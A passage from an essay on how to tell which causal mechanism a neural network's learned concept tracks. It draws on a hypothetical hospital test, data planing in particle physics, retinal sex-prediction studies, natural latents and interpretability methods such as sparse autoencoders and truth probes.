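The orbit and Othello models are tiny by current standards and learned only from lists of positions or moves. They are still enough to refute the claim that near-perfect prediction always requires tracking the mechanism, because one counterexample of any size is enough. But they are weak evidence about how often today's leading systems predict well without tracking the mechanism. Those systems also learn from physics textbooks, and they can write and run programs to test a possible law.

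A system with access to the textbooks may still not apply what is in them. In a small experiment, Vafa and colleagues tested o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three leading models of 2025. For each of five simulated systems, they gave the models a planet's position at 450 times and the size of the force at ten of those times, without saying that it was a force. They then asked for the values at the other 440 times. Most of the answers were poor. All three companies have since released much stronger models, so this result may no longer hold.

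Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, obtained a more encouraging result with larger pretrained models. They adapted six video models to predict how a hanging object swings when an earthquake shakes the ceiling, and added nothing to the training that rewarded obeying the laws of physics. One model, Wan, made accurate predictions for kinds of shaking, objects and scenes that were not in its training data. This is stronger evidence that the model tracks a mechanism than success under the original conditions would be, although the laws of motion were the same in every scene.

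Leading systems also train on a far wider range of situations than the orbit transformer did, so they come closer to meeting the premises of the causal theorems for familiar subjects. But for a new concept, the relevant range is the conditions in which the system has tested that concept. If a leading system formed the blood pattern from one hospital's records, its knowledge of physiology might lead it to the faulty enzyme, as the doctor's knowledge led her to the liver. But it might be just as accurate on that hospital's next hundred patients if the pattern came only from the emergency laboratory's machine.

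## How to find out which mechanism a concept tracks

In the hospital's past records, the patients with the faulty enzyme may be the same gravely ill people whose blood went to the emergency laboratory. If so, the doctors can't tell from the records whether the network's concept tracks the enzyme or the laboratory's machine, however many patients the records cover. They need patients with the faulty enzyme whose blood was tested on a different machine, or patients without it whose blood was tested on the emergency laboratory's machine.

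### A test for two mechanisms

In a hypothetical test, the doctors send blood from ten patients with the faulty enzyme to the ordinary laboratory, which doesn't use the machine. They send blood from ten patients without the fault to the emergency laboratory, which does. The network's concept applies to nine of the first ten patients and one of the second ten.

Suppose that the concept applies with probability 0.9 when the mechanism it tracks is present, and with probability 0.1 when that mechanism is absent. If it tracks A, 18 of the 20 results went the likely way and two went the unlikely way. If it tracks B, only two went the likely way. The results therefore favour A over B by:

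(0.9¹⁸ × 0.1²) / (0.9² × 0.1¹⁸) = 9¹⁶ ≈ 1.9 × 10¹⁵

This is nearly two quadrillion to one, from only twenty patients. The figure depends on the assumed probabilities, but even with 0.6 and 0.4 in place of 0.9 and 0.1, the same results would favour A by more than 650 to 1.

The concept might instead respond to both mechanisms. If it applied whenever either was present, it should have applied to nearly all twenty patients, and if it required both, it should have applied to hardly any. The results favour A alone over each possibility by a factor of 9⁸, or about 43 million.

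### Mechanisms that nobody listed

Now suppose the hospital puts everyone with the faulty enzyme on a low-protein diet, which also changes the blood. All of the first ten patients follow the diet, and none of the second ten do. The twenty results are then equally likely whether the concept tracks the diet or the enzyme, so we can't use them to tell which one it tracks.

The test even makes the diet a more likely explanation than before. If the doctors had given the enzyme and the machine a probability of 45% each and the diet 10%, the test would nearly rule out the machine. The enzyme would rise to 82% and the diet to 18%. Ten thousand more patients chosen in the same way would not change these figures.

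Once someone thinks of the diet, doctors can easily tell its effects from those of the fault by putting some patients without the fault on it and taking some patients with the fault off it. If they could freely choose whether each candidate was present or absent in each of ten kinds of test case, they could tell apart as many as 2¹⁰ = 1,024 candidates, because each could have a different pattern. But a candidate that nobody has listed may have the same pattern as one of the others. The inductive bias probe has the same weakness, since researchers must postulate a state before they can test for it.

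Random assignment gives some protection against mechanisms that nobody has thought of. If the doctors could switch A on or off in each of twenty patients by tossing a coin, an unrelated mechanism would have only about a one in a million chance of matching A in every patient. But nobody can give patients a faulty enzyme, and a drug that repairs one may do other things too. Randomising also can't separate A from its own effects. If the fault raises one substance in the blood, which then alters all the others, the concept may track the substance. Craver argued that a mechanism's boundaries depend on what we want to explain, so whether the substance counts as a different mechanism depends on what the doctors want to explain.

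The exceptions may suggest what is missing. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, recommend studying how AI systems behave in edge cases and where they fail, because this can suggest which mechanism is at work inside them. In the invented test, the concept failed to apply to one patient with the fault and applied to one patient without it. If the first had secretly stopped the diet and the second had started it, the doctors would have good reason to add the diet to their list. They shouldn't conclude too much from two exceptions, though, because they should expect that many even if the concept tracks the enzyme.

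The autoencoders that physicists use to look for unfamiliar collisions have a similar limitation. According to Boge and de Regt, Fraser and colleagues found in 2022 that the best way to train such a network and the best measure of how unusual a collision was depended on the kind of anomaly. Fraser and colleagues concluded that nobody can optimise such a search without some model of the signal.

### Planing away a variable

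Another method from particle physics, *data planing*, can at least show that a list is incomplete. Chang, Cohen and Ostdiek (2017), who named the method in *What is the Machine Learning?*, choose a variable, remove differences in that variable from the data, and see whether a network can still do its task.

Chang and colleagues' main example is a simulation of proton collisions. Some collisions produce a hypothetical heavy particle, which decays into an electron and its antiparticle, a positron. Others produce the same pair in an ordinary way, through a photon. The network receives the energy and three momentum components of each particle in the pair, eight numbers in all, and has to classify the pair by the process that produced it. They measured its success by the AUC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen heavy-particle event a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary one.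 The network's AUC was 0.989, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Physicists would do this by calculating the pair's *invariant mass*. In units where the speed of light is 1, its square is:

m² = (E₁ + E₂)² − |p₁ + p₂|²

Here E₁ and E₂ are the two energies and p₁ and p₂ the two momenta. The invariant masses of heavy-particle events cluster around the mass of the particle, while the number of ordinary events falls smoothly as invariant mass increases. Nobody gave the network this formula, yet adding the invariant mass to its inputs barely changed its score.

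Chang and colleagues planed away the mass by giving each event a smaller weight the more common its mass was among events of its type. If 400 heavy-particle events have masses in one interval and 100 in another, each event in the first counts a quarter as much as each event in the second. This weighting spreads both types of event evenly over all masses, so the mass no longer helps to tell them apart. When they trained new networks on the weighted data, the score fell to 0.494, which is no better than guessing.

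Although Boge and de Regt describe this as the original network losing its ability, the networks that failed were new ones. Their failure shows that, apart from mass, the data contained no difference that a network could find. The original network therefore used the mass or something that carried the same information. But planing can't separate two variables that always go together. In the hospital's old records, weighting the patients to remove the effect of the machine would also remove the effect of the enzyme, so new networks would fail whichever one the original network had used.

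Planing can add to the two-mechanism test, as the second example shows. Chang and colleagues simulated a different heavy particle, one that interacts only with left-handed particles, whose spin points against their direction of motion. Even a simple linear network scored 0.627 after they planed away the mass, so something else in the data distinguished the two types of event.

The researchers looked at the remaining differences and found one in *rapidity*, which measures how fast a particle moves along the line of the beam. In heavy-particle events, the electron's rapidity was usually larger than the positron's. The difference between the two rapidities correlated at 0.90 with the linear network's output. When the researchers planed away both this difference and the mass, a deep network scored 0.532. They could not tell whether the small remainder was physics or noise from dividing the data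 into intervals.

So a score well above 0.5 suggests that the list is missing something. Doctors could also use planing, removing every difference they could think of between patients who recovered and patients who didn't, then checking whether new networks could still predict recovery. If the networks could, that would suggest the doctors had overlooked something, but it wouldn't show what. A score of 0.5 wouldn't prove that their list was complete, since a better network might find a difference that theirs missed.

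To plane away a variable, people must also have the concept of it. Boge and de Regt note that planing away the mass in the first example hardly changed the plots of the other quantities. Someone without the concept of invariant mass might not have noticed that anything was missing. They could plane away the eight inputs one at a time, but the mass depends on how the inputs combine. Planing away all eight jointly would work in principle, but dividing each into ten intervals gives 100 million combinations, most of which would contain no events in a simulation of a million collisions. Doing so would also show only that the network used something in its inputs.

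Chang and colleagues suggest automatically testing many combinations of the inputs to find the one whose removal does the most damage. They would restrict the search to quantities that are the same for all observers, however they are moving. Physicists know to look for these quantities because of the theory of relativity. Nobody has a comparable theory about which combinations of forty blood measurements matter.

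Researchers can also make the search easier by forcing all of a network's information through a layer of only a few numbers. Boge and de Regt describe a 2020 experiment in which Iten and colleagues did this with a network trained to predict the position of a swinging pendulum. Two of the numbers came to match the two constants in the pendulum's equation. When the network instead predicted where the sun and planets would appear from Earth, the layer came to hold angles as seen from the sun. The researchers had a much better chance of identifying so few numbers, but they too did so by comparing them with quantities they already knew.

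### Telling sex from a photograph of the eye

In the physicists' first example, theory had established in advance that mass was the only difference, but nobody knew beforehand what distinguished photographs of men's retinas from photographs of women's. *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2017) describes networks trained on photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, from 284,335 patients. On two further groups of patients, the networks distinguished men's eyes from women's with an AUC of 0.97. Ophthalmologists had never been able to tell them apart. The categories "male" and "female" are old, but the networks sorted photographs into them by signs that no doctor had used.

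To find the signs, Poplin and colleagues made attention maps, which highlight the parts of a photograph that contribute most to a prediction. Ophthalmologists examined the maps for 100 photographs without knowing what the models were predicting. The maps for sex mostly highlighted the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. But the maps came from separate, less powerful models, so the best networks may have relied on something else. A map also shows only location, so it can't show whether a model used the disc's size, shape, colour or edge.

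In June 2020, Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues noted in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* that nobody had yet replicated the result. The following year, *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* reported an AUC of 0.93 for a model that clinicians had built without writing any code. On photographs from another hospital, the model predicted sex correctly for 85% of healthy eyes but only 69% of eyes with disease at the fovea, the small pit responsible for sharp vision. This suggests that the model uses the fovea, although diseased eyes may differ from healthy ones elsewhere too.

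Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence as a gateway to scientific discovery*, tried to identify the visual features that networks use to tell male eyes from female ones, as well as where those features are. They trained networks on a few thousand photographs of healthy eyes and reached AUCs of 0.68 and 0.79 on two test sets. They then used a simpler network to alter photographs so that it would classify them as more male or more female. The "male" versions gained thick vessel-like lines and a dark ring around the optic disc, and the disc stood out more sharply.

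The researchers used these pictures and attention maps to draw up a list of 14 measurements that might differ between the sexes. Nine differed in a set of 100 new photographs. The researchers tested those nine on another 400 photographs, and five differed again. Men's eyes had a darker area around the disc, more vessel branches, more vessel junctions, a greater total vessel length, and more of one quarter of the retina covered by vessels.

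The second round was worth doing. In the first 100 photographs, men and women differed in the number of branches by 1.07 standard deviations, but in the next 400 the difference was only 0.27. The size of the optic disc had looked like one of the better signs, but it was not confirmed. The five confirmed differences ranged from 0.19 to 0.30 standard deviations, and two of them were barely statistically significant.

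Such small differences can't explain the networks' success. If the measurements follow bell curves with equal spread, someone using only the largest difference would guess a person's sex correctly about 56% of the time. If all five measurements were independent, combining them would give an AUC of about 0.65. The true figure is probably lower, because three of the five describe the same vessels. The best networks must therefore use signs other than these five.

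Delavari and colleagues showed that these five signs differ between men and women, and that a network's output responds to something like them. They argue that the networks do use the signs, because the hypotheses came from a network and not from anatomy. The evidence is not enough to show this, since a network could respond to a dark ring only because it tends to come with some other change in the picture. The two-mechanism test is unusually easy to apply here, because researchers can edit photographs. They could give some eyes only the dark ring and others only the extra vessels, and see which change affects the prediction.

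People could at least learn to use the signs. In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, the published version of the study, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues tested 26 ophthalmologists on telling men's eyes from women's. The ophthalmologists began at chance, no better than non-experts, and improved greatly after training on the new signs. So people had adopted, at least in part, a system's way of sorting cases.

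A later study, *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, 2025), applied the approach to patients with retinal damage from diabetes. The researchers matched the men and women for age, ethnicity, blood sugar and severity of disease, so that the network could not rely on differences in these. The network reached an AUC of 0.75. The maps highlighted the centre of the retina in women, and the optic disc and outer vessels in men, whereas in healthy eyes they had been similar for both sexes. The researchers suggest that the disease may take different forms in men and women, but they warn that the maps don't reveal which features the network uses. The network could also have relied on differences between the men and women that the researchers did not match.

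Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues started from anatomy instead of a network. In *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* (2026), they used 42 measurements of colour, disc shape and vessel position to predict sex, and they report 80.4% accuracy in people over 40, compared with 97% for deep learning. The 97% is Poplin and colleagues' AUC, which is not the same as accuracy. But *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters*, an earlier paper from the same group, gives a similar figure of their own as an AUC, so the 80.4% may be one too, and the comparison may be fairer than it looks. Either way, the measurements leave out a good deal of the information the networks use. In March 2026, nine years after the first result, Yamashita and colleagues wrote that the features responsible "remain elusive".

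Retinal thickness is another candidate. *Effects of age, sex, and axial length on macular structure and perfusion* reports that women's retinas are thinner than men's near the centre, even after adjusting for the length of the eye. Thickness might affect how the retina reflects light, but neither list of measurements from photographs included it.

Even a complete list of signs would not identify the mechanisms that produce them. Yamashita and colleagues found that their measurements predicted children's sex with 56% accuracy at an average age of eight and a half, but 73% three years later. They suggest that sex hormones may produce the differences, since puberty begins at about that time. If they are right, the signs form a cluster with a common cause. But people chose which signs to measure, and the networks may rely on others with a different cause.

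### Natural latents

All of these methods begin with candidates that people already have in mind. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask, without needing any candidates, when one reasoner can be sure that it could work out its own concepts from another reasoner's.

They imagine two reasoners, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂. Each explains the connection between the observations with a *latent*, a variable that a model doesn't observe directly but uses to account for what it does observe. Alice's latent may be quite different from Bob's. Wentworth and Lorell call a latent *natural* if it meets two conditions:

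- Mediation: given the latent, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so that someone who knows the latent can't predict X₂ any better by also learning X₁.
- Redundancy: X₁ alone is enough to work out the latent, and so is X₂ alone.

Temperature is their standard example. In a gas that has settled to an even temperature, measuring either of two separate regions reveals the temperature of both, which gives redundancy. Once we know the temperature, the exact motions of the molecules in one region don't help us predict those in the other, which gives mediation. The colour of a bicycle in a photograph may have only redundancy. Any small patch of the frame reveals the colour, but two patches might also share a shadow, which the colour would not account for.

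The translation theorem applies when Bob's latent mediates between X₁ and X₂. Alice can then guarantee that her latent is a function of his, whichever such latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural.

The proof is short when the conditions hold exactly. If Alice's latent is natural, she can calculate it from X₁ alone or from X₂ alone, and the two results always agree. X₁ and X₂ are independent given the value of Bob's latent, so the two results must also be independent given that value. But two quantities that always agree can be independent only if neither varies. The value of Bob's latent therefore determines the value of Alice's.

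For the other direction, Bob can use X₁ itself as his latent. It mediates trivially, because observing X₁ again adds nothing once X₁ is known. If Alice's guarantee covers this case, her latent must be a function of X₁. Bob could also have used X₂, so her latent must be a function of X₂ too, which is the redundancy condition.

Real concepts rarely meet the conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell also prove a version of their result for concepts that meet them approximately. This version measures uncertainty in bits, where a fair coin toss has one bit. In the earlier clinic example, condition K mediates perfectly between the four blood markers, but no single marker shows for certain whether a patient has K. One marker leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about K on average, and three markers leave 0.14.

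Let X₁ be one marker and X₂ the other three. When mediation is exact, the uncertainty about Alice's latent given Bob's is at most the sum of these two figures, 0.61 bits. This is a weak bound, since K started with one bit of uncertainty. The bound tightens quickly with more markers, falling to 0.28 bits with six such markers in two groups of three and to about 0.01 with eighteen in two groups of nine. Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping observations like this, and it could help with a concept that draws on forty blood measurements.

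However, the theorem is about statistics and not causes. Wentworth and Lorell use the arrows in their diagrams only to state which variables are independent given which others. In the earlier database, where the researcher's selection had produced the cluster, every combination of markers was exactly as common as in the clinic. An imaginary variable with K's statistics would therefore mediate between the markers just as well there and be just as redundant, although nothing in anyone's body corresponded to it.

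The guarantee also covers only the observations on which Alice and Bob agree. Suppose they agree about everyone in the database and use equivalent latents, but Alice thinks of hers as a disease and Bob of his as a result of how the researcher selected people. When they meet someone from outside the database who has the first three markers, Alice will give that person a 90% chance of having the fourth, and Bob will say 50%. Bob can therefore translate Alice's concept without knowing what she expects in new conditions.

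This is a serious limit for a superhuman system. The doctors want to understand the network's concept because it predicts recovery better than they can. But if its predictions differ from theirs, the theorem's first assumption fails for the observations that make the concept valuable. They could remove the disagreement by adopting the network's predictions, but they would still need a latent of their own, and the only one available might be trivial, such as the first twenty blood measurements. The theorem would then guarantee that the network's concept is some function of those twenty numbers, though that function could be far too complicated for anyone to understand. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that even when a translation exists, finding it is still hard work.

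The two conditions suggest a test that needs no list of mechanisms. The doctors could divide the forty measurements into two halves, then check whether they can work out the network's internal state from either half alone and whether the halves are uncorrelated among patients in the same state. If both are true, the state is approximately a natural latent, and it summarises whatever connects the two halves.

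The emergency laboratory's machine might pass too, because it affects measurements in both halves. The doctors should therefore choose observations with as few shared causes as possible, such as blood tests from one department and a liver scan from another. A fault in the blood machine can't show up in the scan. If they could work out the state equally well from either, they could rule out the machine and every other peculiarity of the blood laboratory, including ones nobody had listed. The state might still reflect something that affects both, such as how ill the patients are.

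### Which internal state is the concept?

So far, the doctors have known which of the network's internal states to test. In practice, they would first have to find that state, and *mechanistic interpretability*, the study of how trained networks work inside, has no settled method for doing so. Williams and colleagues explain that single units in a network often have no clear role. Many researchers think that networks spread each feature over many units, so that a feature corresponds to a direction in the network's activity.

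To find these directions, researchers often use a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns to describe the first network's activity as a combination of a few features from a large collection. The results depend on the researchers' choices. Changing a setting may replace a single feature with several narrower ones, which researchers call *feature splitting*. They have no principled way to decide which version is correct.

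Williams and colleagues question the assumption that only one way of dividing up a network can be correct. Biologists describe a body in terms of organs, cells or molecules, and none of these is the one true description. Williams and colleagues propose judging a way of dividing up a network by how well it helps people explain, predict and change what the network does. This standard works well for harmless splitting. If one version has a single feature for the faulty enzyme, and another has separate features for the fault in men and in women, the doctors can use whichever suits them.

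Other differences do matter. Suppose that the hospital's network represents the enzyme and the machine separately. The enzyme raises the activity of one unit, giving (1, 0), and the machine raises that of another, giving (0, 1). In the training records the two always coincide, so the activity is either (1, 1) or (0, 0). A sparse autoencoder trained on these records to use as few features as possible will probably find only one, in the direction (1, 1). When the doctors run their test, this feature will be half active both for the ten patients with only the fault and for the ten with only the machine's readings. The doctors may wrongly conclude that the network can't distinguish the two, because the autoencoder has combined them into one feature.

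Training a sparse autoencoder also starts from random numbers, so two runs on the same network may produce different features. A feature that appears in only one run is a poor basis for a claim about what the network has learned, so it makes sense to repeat the extraction and give more weight to features that recur. But recurrence is not enough, because the combined feature in this example could appear every time. The doctors would do better to include patients with only one of the two mechanisms in the data from which they extract the features.

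Research on language models shows how a promising state can turn out to be something else. Several teams trained probes to read from a model's internal activity whether a statement was true, and one team described this as extracting the model's belief. According to Williams and colleagues, the philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that the probes generalised badly to new statements. Levinstein and Herrmann also argued that a state counts as a belief only if the model uses it in the right way. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark responded by building new sets of statements and altering the internal states to see whether the model's answers changed. Building new sets of statements resembles finding patients who have only the fault, and altering the states checks whether they affect what the system does.

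Williams and colleagues also warn that researchers use the word "feature" both for a part of the network and for the property that the part represents. Finding a direction that is active for certain patients identifies the part, but better extraction alone can't show whether it represents a faulty enzyme, a failing liver or a diet.

### Asking the system

If people can't complete the list of candidates, the system might be able to add to it. Boge and de Regt discuss a 2022 proposal by Krenn and colleagues, who distinguish AI that inspires new ideas in scientists from AI that understands something itself and can teach it. Krenn and colleagues would test for the second kind by having the system explain a theory to a human student. A referee would then question both, and the system would pass if the referee could not tell whose explanations were better.

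In later work with de Regt, Barman and colleagues suggest measuring understanding with three sorts of question: what is the case, why it is, and what would happen if something changed. The last sort is the most useful to the doctors, because they can check the answers in patients. If a system attributes its prediction to a faulty enzyme, the doctors can ask how a treatment that repaired the enzyme would affect the blood, and then check.

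Even a good answer would not prove that the concept tracks the enzyme. A system trained on medical textbooks might explain a patient's illness correctly even if the internal state behind its prediction responded to the machine. But the doctors can use its suggestions without trusting its account of how it works. If it mentions the low-protein diet, they can find ten patients with the fault who don't follow the diet, and ten without the fault who do.
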